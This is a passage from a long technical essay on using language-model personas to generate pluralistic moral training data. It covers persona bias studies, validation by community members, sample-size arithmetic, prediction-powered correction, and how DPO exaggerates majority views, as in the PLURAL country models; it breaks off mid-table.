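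Choosing the label requires some knowledge of the group. In group C, where daughters do most of the caring, a shopkeeper's sister might well have different reasons from his. If she does, identical answers from the two of them would be an error.

The effect of a persona label is easiest to see on questions with a correct answer, where the label should make no difference. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) found that an early ChatGPT model scored 33% lower on reasoning tasks, on average, when playing a physically disabled person than when playing an able-bodied one. Persona labels still affect tone in more recent models. In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026), AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki had four small models play 12 personas and rate their emotional reactions to the same headlines. Of 84 statistically significant differences between Black and White personas, 82 showed a more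 negative reaction from the Black persona, and the gap persisted for headlines unrelated to race.

The broadest swap test has more favourable results. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer 68 questions about attitudes to change, engagement and performance at work, as personas based on real Lithuanian employees. 263 employees had answered the same questions. They then changed one field of each persona at a time. The table gives the average effect of each change, in standard deviations of the human answers, beside the real difference between the two groups of employees.

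| Field changed | Shift in the models' answers | Difference between real groups |
|---|---|---|
| Manager or not | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| University or secondary education | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Woman or man | 0.06 | None detected |

Changing each field moved the models' answers by about the right amount, and the unsupported effect of gender was small. This is good evidence that personas don't always exaggerate demographic labels. However, real managers also differ from other employees in age, education and other ways. If those differences explain part of the 0.46, changing the job title alone should move the answers by less than that. The education figure is also uncertain, since only 15 employees had no more than secondary education. And the answers are ratings of one's working life, so they don't show whether a swap would change someone's moral reasons.

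The wording of a question can also introduce labels. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that replacing one contested term with another reversed which side of a political issue a model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for open models and 4.2% for closed models. "Assisted dying" and "assisted suicide" are one such pair of terms. A developer should ask the question with each term and check that the visitor's reasons stay the same.

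### Answers that fit together too well

Real people are inconsistent. The pharmacist may be divorced and see no conflict between that and his views on Church teaching. A model given the description "devout Catholic" may instead derive every answer from doctrine, which would make the persona easy to understand but unlike most parishioners.

*Plausible but Not Valid* measures this with a standard psychometric check. Each questionnaire contains several scales that should capture different things, such as doing one's own tasks well and helping colleagues. The check divides the typical correlation between questions on two different scales by the typical correlation between questions on the same scale. If the result is above 0.85, the two scales are too alike to count as separate. This happened for 33% of the pairs of scales in the human answers and 67% in the models' answers. Only one of the 37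 models, a large Qwen model, did as well as people.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė hypothesize that a language model takes a detailed persona to have a single character, such as "hardworking", and answers everything accordingly. The excess coherence also affected conclusions about causes. In the human data, the estimated indirect effect linking attitudes to change and performance through engagement was 0.16. In the typical language model's data, it was 0.42. Of seven other pathways with no detectable effect in people, four had one in the pooled simulated answers.

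Their overall score combines properties like these, and a score of 1 means a perfect match to the human data. The best model scored 0.81. A statistical program that used no language model and was fitted to other employees' answers scored 0.82, and the real answers of the people being simulated scored 0.89. Given one real and one simulated questionnaire, a simple classifier would typically pick out the real one 99% of the time. Neither an instruction to avoid these biases nor examples of real people's answers closed the gap.

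The data come from one country and don't directly measure moral views, but the result is consistent with Bang and colleagues' finding that ordinary personas' opinions on unrelated issues correlate far more strongly than people's. A developer could test whether this holds for moral questions by giving members and personas the same ten dilemmas and measuring how well each answer predicts the others within each group.

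Within a single question, models may connect reasons and verdicts too loosely. In two of the studies that Pate and colleagues reran, people also rated the arguments for and against a policy. Across the experimental conditions, these ratings correlated with support for the policy at 0.79 and 0.90. The best models reached 0.77 and 0.66, and most were much lower. Wu and Dreher found that people thought less of the doctor's character the more hostility they saw, and that this link was significantly weaker in four of the five models. Some of this may be an artefact, because the models' ratings clustered near the top of the scale, which weakens correlations. If the pattern is real, personas that are too consistent across topics also connect their reasons too loosely to the verdicts those reasons are meant to support.

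### Personas defined by values instead of demographics

If a demographic label makes the model guess at someone's reasons, a developer can state the reasons in the persona instead. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) does this with a system called EthosAgents. For each medical question, a model invents six personas, each with a name, a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a role. One, a "Public Health Steward", values collective wellbeing, reasons as a utilitarian and has a duty to reduce harm to the population. A model then comments on the question as each persona. The main model summarises the comments, picks one to follow or averages their predictions, depending on the kind of pluralism the developer wants.

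The researchers tested seven main models on VITAL, a benchmark of health questions that involve conflicting values. They measured Overton pluralism as the share of relevant values that the final answer covered. With Qwen2.5-7B, coverage rose from 32.4% without personas to 44.3% with EthosAgents. Five of the seven models did best with EthosAgents, but coverage fell from 38.6% to 30.2% for Gemma-7B and from 26.7% to 21.1% for ChatGPT. For all seven models, EthosAgents scored higher than an earlier method that uses separate models trained on different communities' texts. It also matched human answer distributions more closely than the alternatives, and it was usually better at adopting a requested value. People and GPT-4 mostly judged its answers to be more pluralistic, but the human judges included two of the paper's authors and agreed with each other only modestly.

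The method seems useful for making sure that an answer doesn't leave out a whole kind of consideration. But an answer can cover a value with very little reasoning, since a sentence that names the sanctity of life may be enough. The personas also reason from textbook positions that few people hold in pure form. *Simulating Ethics* (2025) stages debates between experts played by models. Its Catholic bioethicist follows papal documents and distinguishes ordinary from extraordinary treatment, and would represent the pharmacist quite well. The visitor shares the pharmacist's religion and verdict, but her argument doesn't come from an encyclical, so a set of personas built from ethical frameworks could easily leave her out.

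Using values from real people, as Abels and colleagues' personas do, avoids some of this. An interview in which the visitor explains what she has seen would also supply the reasons behind her values.

### Whether it matters who wrote the reasons

One could reply that this testing is irrelevant, since a good argument is worth learning from no matter who wrote it. Schröder and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues in which participants rated GPT-4o's moral reasoning slightly above that of a representative American sample and of an expert ethicist. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) notes that models can tailor examples and counterarguments to a person's concerns. The woman with the 81-year-old father might learn more from a clear case for taking him in than from what the shopkeeper said about it.

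An Overton pluralistic model needs strong arguments and doesn't have to attribute them to anyone. But high ratings from the general public mostly show that a reason appeals to the majority, so choosing texts by those ratings would again favour the majority's reasons. And a generating model that never learned group C's view of the house cannot supply it, however persuasive the arguments it generates.

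The reply fails completely when the training data attributes the reasons to particular people. Text introduced with "here is an argument against assisted dying" only needs to give a good argument, but "here is why people in this parish oppose it" is a claim about real people, which can be false even if the argument is good. Developers can label the two kinds of text differently and apply the four tests only to text that attributes reasons to a group. A steerable model needs this kind of text because users will ask it for the views of named groups.

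## Having members of the simulated communities judge the data

When a training text explains why people in a parish oppose assisted dying, the parishioners can best tell whether the explanation is true of them. The developer has to ask them to read it, because a text could pass every earlier test and still contain nothing that anyone in the parish would say.

### What earlier checks have tested

The people who check personas often come from outside the group being simulated. To check PERSONA, for example, Castricato and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Four participants imitated each of 20 personas on 10 questions, and the researchers compared the majority answer with GPT-4's. Agreement was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, which counts chance agreement as 0. For a choice between two equally popular answers, that is 80–90% agreement.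 Another passage in the paper ranks Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large above GPT-4, so it is unclear which model did best.

The result shows that GPT-4 and strangers draw similar conclusions from a description, but perhaps because they share a stereotype. If both assume that a Pentecostal grandmother would object to a glass of wine, their kappa rises even if she wouldn't. Castricato and colleagues acknowledge that models may role-play members of marginalised groups less well, and 20 personas are too few to test this.

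The Collective Intelligence Project's *Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* tests how well a model predicts a group's survey answers. The model receives the group's profile and some of its members' real answers, for instance that 70% of urban American women aged 18–25 find an emotional bond with a pet completely acceptable. It then predicts how the group's answers divide on a new question, such as bonds with AI chatbots. The framework scores how accurate the predictions are, how well they adapt to new information about a group, and whether the model does equally well for every population. Equal performance is not enough by itself, since a model could be equally bad for everyone. The project has piloted the test with data from its Global Dialogues, deliberations about AI with thousands of participants around the world. The test is a sensible way to detect when a model gets a group's stance wrong,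 but the groups' members don't read anything the model writes.

In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) collected members' own words by asking 126 Americans six questions, such as "Please describe your average day". They asked the personas the same questions. The models overused racially coded words such as "heritage", "resilience" and "abuela" (grandmother), while people of every race wrote mostly about work, family and other people. The personas were also more cheerful. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average sentiment was 0.81 for Hispanic personas and 0.48 for Hispanic participants. The researchers call this benevolent bias because the positive language hides a stereotype.

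The personas also varied less than people did, especially when they represented minorities. When the prompt specified only race, a measure of how much texts differ in meaning was 1.10 for Native American personas and 1.91 for Native American participants. The figures for white personas and participants were 1.68 and 1.92. Each of the five main racial groups contained only 21 to 28 participants, and nobody asked the participants what they thought of the personas.

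*Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) likewise found that posts by simulated disabled people were more positive than Reddit posts by real ones. That comparison may exaggerate the difference, since people might post on Reddit mainly when they need help.

Fewer studies have asked community members to judge what a model produces. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites focus groups in which disabled participants found model outputs subtly offensive and reductive. The most detailed account is *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), a study with 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India. It concerns images rather than text, but much of the method would transfer. None of these studies had members of a small religious community judge moral reasoning attributed to them, so a developer would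 have to design that study.

### Finding members

The developer first has to decide who counts as a member. Self-identification is a reasonable default. The screening form in *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (2026) asks whether people identify as queer or as part of the LGBTQ community, then lets them choose more than one gender identity and orientation. For group C, the form could also ask whether people grew up in the community, still take part in it or have left. Former members may know the community's reasoning well but have their own motives for describing it harshly, so the developer should report their judgments separately.

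Small differences in the wording of a recruitment call can change who responds. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), a workshop study of image models, recruited people who called themselves "queer artists" and warns that a call for LGBTQ+ artists might have led to different findings. All its participants lived in the United States and spoke English, and as far as the researchers knew, none lived in a rural area.

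Relatives and professionals may know a group well, but they are not members of it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, interviewed ten caregivers and professionals about simulated people with Down syndrome. They argue that caregivers are reliable proxies when someone cannot answer directly, and cite caregivers' accuracy on quality-of-life questionnaires. But it is easier to report on a son's health than to report how he would reason about a moral question. A parent may also share the common belief that people with Down syndrome are always cheerful and affectionate. It would be better to help people answer for themselves where possible, and to disclose when a proxy has answered.

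General crowd-work platforms have few members of small groups. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) recruited 97 people on Prolific, of whom 2% identified as nonbinary. That sample is acceptable for studying what society thinks of nonbinary people, but two nonbinary participants are too few to establish whether a portrayal of nonbinary people is accurate. If group C makes up 2% of a platform's users, finding 96 members means screening about 4,800 people, and the sample will include only members who do online piecework.

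Qadri and colleagues instead recruited through local partners, two of them university researchers who had worked with marginalised communities. The partners emailed local institutions, past participants and their own contacts, and advised on which social differences mattered in each country. Hindus, for example, are a minority in Pakistan but not in India. For group C, the developer should use several partners with different connections. If the only partner is a religious leader, word of the study may reach hardly any of the 10% who reject the duty to take in a parent.

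### What to show them

The study needs texts by real members for comparison, because members will also find some of those odd. It could run as follows:

1. Ask some members to answer the moral questions in their own words, without mentioning AI.
2. Pair each answer with a persona's answer to the same question that has the same stance and a similar length.
3. Add answers by outsiders who are imitating members, as Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson did in their test for misportrayal.
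4. Mix the texts, remove the labels and have other members judge them individually.
5. Ask the judges at the end which texts they think a model wrote.
6. Bring some of the judges together to discuss the texts on which they disagreed.

If members rate the personas no higher than the outsiders' imitations, the personas add little beyond what an outsider could invent. The developer also has to make sure that people wrote the human texts. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues began with 141 participants and removed 15 after checks for machine-written or copied answers.

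Judges may still recognise a machine's text after the labels are removed. In *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025), participants could distinguish ten model-written personas from ten written by specialists in human–computer interaction. They found the model-written ones more informative and consistent, but also somewhat robotic. The developer can use the guesses in step 5 to check whether judges marked a text down only because they recognised a machine's style. Even if judges cannot identify the machine's texts, the content may be wrong, since a fluent stereotype can fool them too.

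The developer can also hide the words that name the group. In *Unequal Voices* (2025), annotators read model-written texts with identity terms removed and guessed whether the person portrayed was queer. For group C, judges who can still identify the community should say which details identified it. The idea that the house belongs to the family would be an encouraging answer, but a grandmother stirring a pot would be a bad sign.

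### Typical, possible and personally held

The question "Is this accurate?" is too vague, because members can reasonably answer it in at least three ways. The table shows how 96 members of group C might judge three texts about the ageing parent.

| Text | Typical of the group | A member could have said it | My own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The house belongs to the family, so the daughter cannot refuse him | 84% | 97% | 79% |
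| He beat us, and I owe him nothing | 9% | 91% | 14% |
| My rich heritage teaches me to cherish our elders | 72% | 31% | 80% |

The second text is atypical, and few members agree with it, but nearly all of them can imagine someone saying it. A developer who kept only typical texts would delete it, along with most of the group's dissent. Members agree with the sentiment of the third text and consider it typical, but most have never heard anyone talk like that.

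The best question for deciding which texts to keep is therefore whether a member of the community could have said them. This test is lenient, because almost any group includes someone who might say almost anything, so the developer should compare the pass rate for the personas' texts with the rate for human texts. If 95% of the human texts pass and only 60% of the personas' texts do, something is wrong with the personas.

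Typicality matters more for deciding how many texts of each kind to include, but members don't always know what is typical. In Qadri and colleagues' Pakistani workshop, participants from different places were surprised by how differently others celebrated the holiday Nauroz. Asking members for their own views helps check their judgments of what is typical. If 30% of members privately reject the duty and almost everyone calls rejecting it atypical, the group is less united than its members believe.

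In a small community, admitting to an unpopular view can be risky. The developer should ask about people's own views last, make the question optional and store the answers without names. The German screening form tells people that the stereotypes they report will not count as their own opinions, and a similar note would help here.

### How many members to ask

The number depends on the margin of error. To estimate a share *p* to within *e*, with 95% confidence, the developer needs

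$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

members. The requirement is highest when *p* is 50%, where it comes to 96 people for a margin of 10 points and 384 for a margin of 5. Ten communities therefore need 960 or 3,840 people. At $30 for an hour's work, their pay would come to $28,800 or $115,200, before the cost of translators and local partners. A community with only 500 adults needs fewer, about 81 or 217, but 217 is 43% of all the adults in it.

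These figures assume random sampling, but recruiting through partners is not random, and the margin of error doesn't include errors from reaching the wrong people. Comparisons also need larger samples. If 96 members judge the human texts and a different 96 judge the personas' texts, the difference between the two shares has a margin of error of about 14 points. Having the same people judge both sets of texts usually narrows that margin.

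Asking each person to judge more texts adds less information than the number of judgments suggests, because some people are strict and others lenient. Suppose 96 members judge 10 texts each, and two judgments by the same person correlate at 0.2. The 960 judgments then contain about as much information as 343 independent ones, so the margin of error is 5.3 points instead of 3.2. The developer also needs judgments of a reasonable number of different texts. If a thousand texts are divided equally among three groups, group C's share is about 333, and the developer would learn little about the other 323 from 960 judgments of the same 10.

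### Correcting a large simulation with a small sample

If people are expensive and personas are cheap, it is natural to ask whether a few of the former can correct many of the latter. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, review methods for doing this, including one called prediction-powered inference. The researcher collects real answers from *n* people, simulates the same people, and then simulates a much larger number *N* of others. The corrected average is

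$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{Y}_n + \lambda\left(\bar{f}_N - \bar{f}_n\right)$$

where *Y* stands for the real answers and *f* for the simulated ones. The weight λ sets how much the simulation counts, and the researcher chooses it to make the estimate as precise as possible.

Suppose 88% of 100 members of group C accept the duty, but only 64% of their personas do. Among 10,000 other personas, 66% accept it. With λ at 1, the corrected figure is 88 + (66 − 64), or 90%. The model underestimates agreement by 24 points in both sets of personas, so the error cancels out. The remaining 2-point difference suggests that the 100 people happened to be slightly less accepting than the group as a whole.

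The method works even when the model is biased, but it adds little information unless the model can tell which people will differ from the rest. With a very large simulation and the best λ, *n* people are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

people, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated answers. Peng and colleagues' digital twins had a correlation of about 0.2, which would make 100 people worth 104. Doubling the value of the sample would take a correlation of 0.71. If every persona from group C gives the group's usual answer, the correlation within the group is zero and the simulation adds nothing.

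The results so far fit this pattern. Hullman and colleagues report a study that combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The combined data were as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. Another project used 100 human responses with two large social surveys and gained up to 14%. Hullman and colleagues point out that researchers may not need the simulation by the time they have enough human answers to estimate the correction reliably.

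The correction also works only if the people and the personas come from the same population or are weighted to make them comparable. If the 100 members are mostly young city dwellers and the personas are not, the corrected figure can still be wrong. A correction estimated for groups A and B also cannot be applied to group C.

A more basic limitation for training data is that the method corrects only the average judgment, not the predictions for individual texts. A developer could have members judge 100 texts and a model predict their judgments of 10,000. The corrected estimate might be that members would reject 30% of the 10,000. That is useful to know before training, but it doesn't identify which 3,000 texts they would reject.

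Skipping the correction is risky even when the model is usually right. Hullman and colleagues describe a simulation in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly. Treating its labels as human labels distorted the estimated relationship by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when errors are more common in some groups than others, as they usually are with personas.

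### When members disagree

Averaging the judgments can hide the most useful information in them. If a text gets a middling score because older members of group C recognise it and younger ones don't, the developer should keep it and attribute it to older members. So the developer should record every judgment with the judge's relevant background, as far as privacy allows.

Qadri and colleagues had participants comment on images individually before a four-hour workshop, so that talkative members could not sway the others' initial opinions. The researchers deliberately left "good" and "representation" undefined. Participants cared about five things: factual errors, missing elements, details specific to their own subculture, whether the elements belonged together, and what the image implied about them. One Pakistani participant said a picture of women in jewellery at a press club was wrong because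 women go there to protest. An outsider would first check whether the building looked right, which was the easiest thing to judge and the least revealing.

Some participants disagreed about what a representation is for. One objected to images in which all Pakistani women wore traditional clothes. Another replied that the images should represent the culture and not "a small minority of women". The first answered that one picture in four could show a woman from a modern society. Developers face the same choice between proportional sampling and coverage, and more ratings won't settle it. The developer has to choose an aim and tell the judges what it is.

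The judges also need to know what they can change. A workable arrangement might give them these powers:

- Any member can correct a factual error, such as a ritual on the wrong day.
- Members can remove the group's name from a text that they agree no member would write. The developer may still use the argument without attributing it to them.
- Someone whose interview became a persona can withdraw it, along with every text generated from it.
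- A majority cannot delete a text merely because it expresses an unpopular view, if some members say that they hold it.

Withdrawal requires a record of which persona produced each text, and it has to happen before training, because removing a text's influence from a finished model is much harder. Members shouldn't have to justify every objection, since participants in Qadri and colleagues' study often knew that an image was wrong but could say only that it had "a vibe". Even these powers may not amount to real participation, because the developer still decides what the final model is for.

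### When members approve a stereotype

Members might approve a text because it flatters them or because they have heard the same thing all their lives. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) offer some evidence for this worry in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*. Disabled participants evaluated comments on ableist language by GPT-4o and by trained members of the disability community. They agreed equally with both sets of comments but significantly preferred the model's, for their consistency and accessible style. They also valued the emotional depth and cultural grounding of the human comments, which their overall preference alone would not have shown.

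Those comments explained a problem and were not written as if by a disabled person, so the study doesn't show that people mistake stereotypes of themselves for the truth. Other evidence suggests that people often notice such stereotypes. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* also mentions research in which disabled people called models' explanations of ableism "cold, calculated, and condescending". One of Qadri and colleagues' participants said that officials would want Pakistan "whitewashed", whereas "we want to have stray cats and [electricity] poles".

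The developer can reduce the risk by never asking members which text they prefer. Having judges write their own answer before they read any others should also help, because they can then compare a flattering text with their own and say what it leaves out, such as the quarrel over who gets the downstairs room.

The developer can also measure how easily the judges accept flattery by mixing in some deliberately flattering and false texts, with details that members have already confirmed don't occur in the community. Suppose members say that 95% of the human texts, 88% of the personas' texts and 85% of the planted texts could have come from a member. The 88% is then very weak evidence that the personas' texts are realistic, however many people took part. It would be considerably stronger evidence if the judges accepted only 20% of the planted texts.

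A familiar description can also be true. Most members of group C do believe that children must house their parents, so a judge who recognises that belief is not making a mistake. But a set of texts that expressed only that belief would be faulty, and judges can't detect this by reading the texts one at a time. The developer should therefore also show each judge a sample of 20 texts together and ask who in the community is missing.

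## Training on the data and measuring the final model

Even if members of group C accept every text in a dataset, the final model can still have a single view of ageing parents. What it learns depends on the prompt that accompanies each text and on the training method, and some common methods produce a model with one view even when the population is divided.

### What to put in the prompt

Suppose the responses in the SFT examples are the nurse's, the bus driver's and the shopkeeper's answers to the woman with the 81-year-old father. If the developer keeps each persona's description in the prompt, the model learns to answer like the shopkeeper when it reads about someone like him. This teaches steering, but it teaches the model less about what to tell a user who supplies no description, so the default answer may hardly change.

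If the developer removes the descriptions, all three answers follow the same question. The model then does best by giving each kind of answer some probability, and ideally it learns the mix

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_k w_k\,P(y \mid x, k)$$

where *x* is the question, *y* is an answer and *w* is the share of the texts that come from group *k*. The result is a distributionally pluralistic model, in whatever proportions the developer chose for the personas. Users can't see whose view a reply expresses, and someone who asks twice may get opposite advice.

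The third option is to train one model per group. The developer can leave the original model unchanged and train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each group, which takes less computation than training a full model each time. But someone has to decide which adapter to use for the woman. If the system picks group C's because of where she lives, she gets the view of a community she may have left. Such models may also favor their group's side too readily. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) aligned models with separate groups, including Democrats and Republicans, and gave them posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In two examples, each model's response supported the side favored in its own training data on the most similar survey question.

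None of these options produces an Overton pluralistic model, because each text expresses only one view. To train one, the developer needs examples in which a single response presents the nurse's, the bus driver's and the shopkeeper's arguments.

### How varied data can produce a uniform model

Suppose people choose between two responses, "yes, you must take him in" and "no, you need not", and a share *p* of them prefers yes. DPO and RLHF both assume that this share depends on the difference in reward *r* between the two:

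$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{yes}}-r_{\text{no}})}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad r_{\text{yes}}-r_{\text{no}} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Training looks for the model π that earns the most reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

KL measures how far the probabilities have moved, and β sets how much that costs. The best solution multiplies each response's starting probability by *e* to the power of *r*/β and rescales the results to add up to 1. Dividing the value for yes by the value for no gives

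$$\frac{\pi(\text{yes})}{\pi(\text{no})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(\text{yes})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(\text{no})}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In the invented population, *p* is 35.7%, so the odds of preferring yes are 0.555. If the model starts from even odds, its final odds depend only on β.

| β | Share of "yes" answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 35.7% |
| 0.5 | 23.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% |
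| 0.01 | Practically 0 |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove an equivalent result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* and note that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, an 80% majority becomes 99.9999%. To finish by saying yes 35.7% of the time at that setting, the model would have to start by saying yes 99.5% of the time.

Ideal imitation training does not have this problem. If a share *p* of the example responses say yes and the model says yes with probability *q*, the SFT loss is

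$$-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

which is lowest when *q* = *p*. The model keeps the 35.7%.

The DPO result assumes that everyone compares the same two responses and prefers the one that matches their own stance, that the developer pools the choices without identifying who made them, that the model can represent any set of probabilities, and that training continues until it reaches the optimum. Real training usually stops well before that. The pairs may also have a different structure. In PERSONA, the rejected response is always GPT-4's generic answer, so the shopkeeper's text is never compared with the nurse's, and the formula is little help in predicting which of them would win. DPO also has little moral disagreement to learn from when the paired responses are too alike, the problem that *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* identified.

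The formula therefore predicts the direction of the pressure better than the exact result. Experimental results match the predicted direction. When Dierking and colleagues weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting model, in both RLHF and DPO, models became harder to steer toward the side that training opposed. The same happened on questions about work and family, which the researchers had kept out of the training data.

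Naming the group in the prompt, or training a model per group, only partly solves the problem, because DPO still exaggerates the majority view within each group. The table assumes β = 0.1, even starting odds and users drawn from the three groups in proportion.

| Training | A | B | C | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal SFT, group in the prompt | 30% | 55% | 90% | 35.7% |
| DPO optimum, group in the prompt | 0.02% | 88% | 100% | 17.9% |
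| DPO optimum, no group in the prompt | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

In the middle row, the gap between groups A and B has grown from 25 points to 88, and the members of group C who reject the duty have disappeared. The final model would caricature all three groups even if the generating model had portrayed them perfectly. DPO works better with detailed backstories of individuals than with group labels. If the prompt says enough about one person to determine what he thinks, nearly all the preferences that follow it favor the same answer, and sharpening them does little harm.

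Sharpening can be useful for removing noise. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagreed 37% of the time in the preference data they trained on, and that researchers attribute much of this to random error. A model that reproduced all of this disagreement would be worse. Their alternative, Soft Preference Learning, gives the developer separate controls for how varied the answers are and how close they stay to the starting model's. One setting keeps the 35.7% exactly if the model starts from even odds. Slocum and colleagues got the best results between that setting and ordinary DPO, because quality fell as variety increased. Dierking and colleagues propose setting the proportions directly. The developer states how often each stance should appear, a judge model identifies the stance of each answer, and training maximises reward while keeping the proportions near the target. In their experiments,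 this raised the reward on one value dimension and moved the proportions on another closer to the target.

### PLURAL and its country models

Two projects from 2024, CultureLLM and CulturePark, had already used the World Values Survey to make training data. As Agarwal and colleagues describe them, CulturePark took only the survey's questions and let models answer from what they had absorbed about each culture, while CultureLLM worked from country-level summaries, which lose the differences between people in the same country. Agarwal and colleagues built PLURAL from individual respondents' answers instead:

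1. They drew 100 people per country from the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 92 countries, and matched each sample to the country on sex, age and education.
2. They kept 41 of the survey's 59 groups of questions, those about how people ought to behave or what is worth pursuing.
3. For each person and group of questions, a language model read the person's answers and demographics and wrote five everyday questions, each with a position the person would prefer and one they would reject.
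4. A model expanded both positions into full, persuasive answers.

In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month. The preferred answer advises against it and suggests reporting the conditions through official channels.

The dataset covers 25 countries according to the preprint's abstract, but 20 according to Agarwal and colleagues' abstract on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The preprint's text also gives 20 and names them. Five questions for each of 41 groups and 100 people make 20,500 pairs per country, so the stated total of about 500,000 fits 25 countries better, but the list of 20 names is stronger evidence.

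Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 of the pairs by hand and judged 98% faithful to the respondent's survey answers. There were occasional errors, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. They then used DPO, with β at 0.1, to train a separate Llama-3.1-8B adapter for each of five countries. PLURAL's training results therefore don't show that one model can reflect several countries' values at once.

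To test the adapters, they used GLOBE, a study that scored societies on nine cultural dimensions, such as how much people value performance or accept hierarchy. Each model answered 100 questions per dimension, GPT-5 Mini placed every answer on a scale from 1 to 7, and the error was the average distance from the country's GLOBE score. Training reduced this error by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India), and scores on a test of general knowledge did not decline. Telling the untrained model which country the user came from reduced the error by only 1.4–6.3%, which was not statistically significant. Putting the country's actual GLOBE scores in the prompt often gave no improvement, even though the prompt contained the answer. For Brazil, the same training reduced the error of two Qwen models by only 6–7%.

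For India, Agarwal and colleagues also made training data from about 1,300 PersonaHub personas whose descriptions mention India, using the same procedure.

| Training data for India | Error | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | |
| PersonaHub, about 5,000 pairs | 1.213 | −7.0% |
| PLURAL, 5,000 pairs | 1.069 | −18.1% |
| PLURAL, all pairs | 0.943 | −27.7% |

With equal amounts of data, real survey answers from PLURAL helped more than twice as much as invented personas from PersonaHub. This is the most direct evidence that the source of a persona's views still matters after training. However, it comes from one country, and the source of the views is not the only difference between the datasets, since only PLURAL's respondents match India's population.

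Human judges also preferred the trained models. In a blind comparison, 176 people from India, Brazil and Japan read pairs of answers and chose the one more typical of values in their country. The estimated probability of choosing the PLURAL model over the untrained one was 0.66 overall, 0.72 in India and 0.71 in Japan. In Brazil it was 0.58, which was not significantly better than chance. Against models trained on Community Alignment, a dataset of real people's choices, the overall probability was 0.57, also not significantly better than chance, although Indian judges did prefer PLURAL (0.62). The Community Alignment models had two to three times as many training pairs, so it is fairly impressive that the synthetic data did no worse. However, asking which answer is typical favors models that express the majority's values, and judges might also choose an answer that stereotypes Japan, for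 example. Of the 68 Indian judges, 52 were under 30 and 53 were men.

The models' scores for gender equality hardly changed. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that existing safety training limited the change, since matching some countries would mean endorsing unequal rights to work for men and women. If that is right, the final model can fail to reproduce a view that is accurately represented in the data, and the developer has to decide whether that is a failure. The scores for humane orientation, which concerns kindness and generosity, moved away from the countries' real scores.

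The most worrying result is that the five models were so alike, even though each country had its own. The average distance between two countries' real profiles is 0.494, but between two of the trained models it was 0.089, or 18% of the real distance. SFT on the preferred answers kept 23% of the real distance after one pass through the data and 30% after two.

This also makes the reductions in error harder to interpret. Suppose the untrained model scores half a point too low for every country on some dimension. Moving all five models up by half a point would reduce every model's error, even if none of them had learned how the countries differ. A simple check is to measure the Indian model's error against Japan's profile. If it is about as low as the Japanese model's, most of the improvement comes from a shift shared by all the models.

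Short training is a more likely cause of the similarity than DPO's optimum, since fully sharpened country models would move apart wherever their majorities disagree. All five adapters started from the same model and saw their data once, and SFT kept more variation when it ran longer. Part of the gap may also come from the measurements, since the countries' profiles come from middle managers' questionnaires and the models' from a judge's scores for free text.

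The pairs contain variation within each country because respondents disagree, but each adapter is trained on pooled pairs from all its country's respondents, and DPO favours the majority when data is pooled this way. The GLOBE test could not have detected a loss of this variation because it used temperature 0, so each model gave one answer per question, and it compared only averages.

### What real ratings by different groups do to a model

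With synthetic data, it can be hard to tell whether a problem comes from the personas or the training, so a study with real people's ratings is a useful comparison. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. They used DPO to train separate models on ratings by women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, and repeated this with seven base models.

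The models differed only slightly. Those trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and those trained on White participants' ratings had a similar lead over those trained on Black participants'. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 points less toxic than those trained on men's. Black participants had rated the same responses as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants had, so their ratings may have given the training less to correct. GPT-4o-mini also scored every model by one standard, which may be closer to some groups' standards than to others'. The differences in emotional awareness are therefore not evidence that the models learned each group's idea of it.

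The study also compared ways of handling disagreement among people who rated the same response, and measured how much each version of the data changed the final model's toxicity score.

| Data used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
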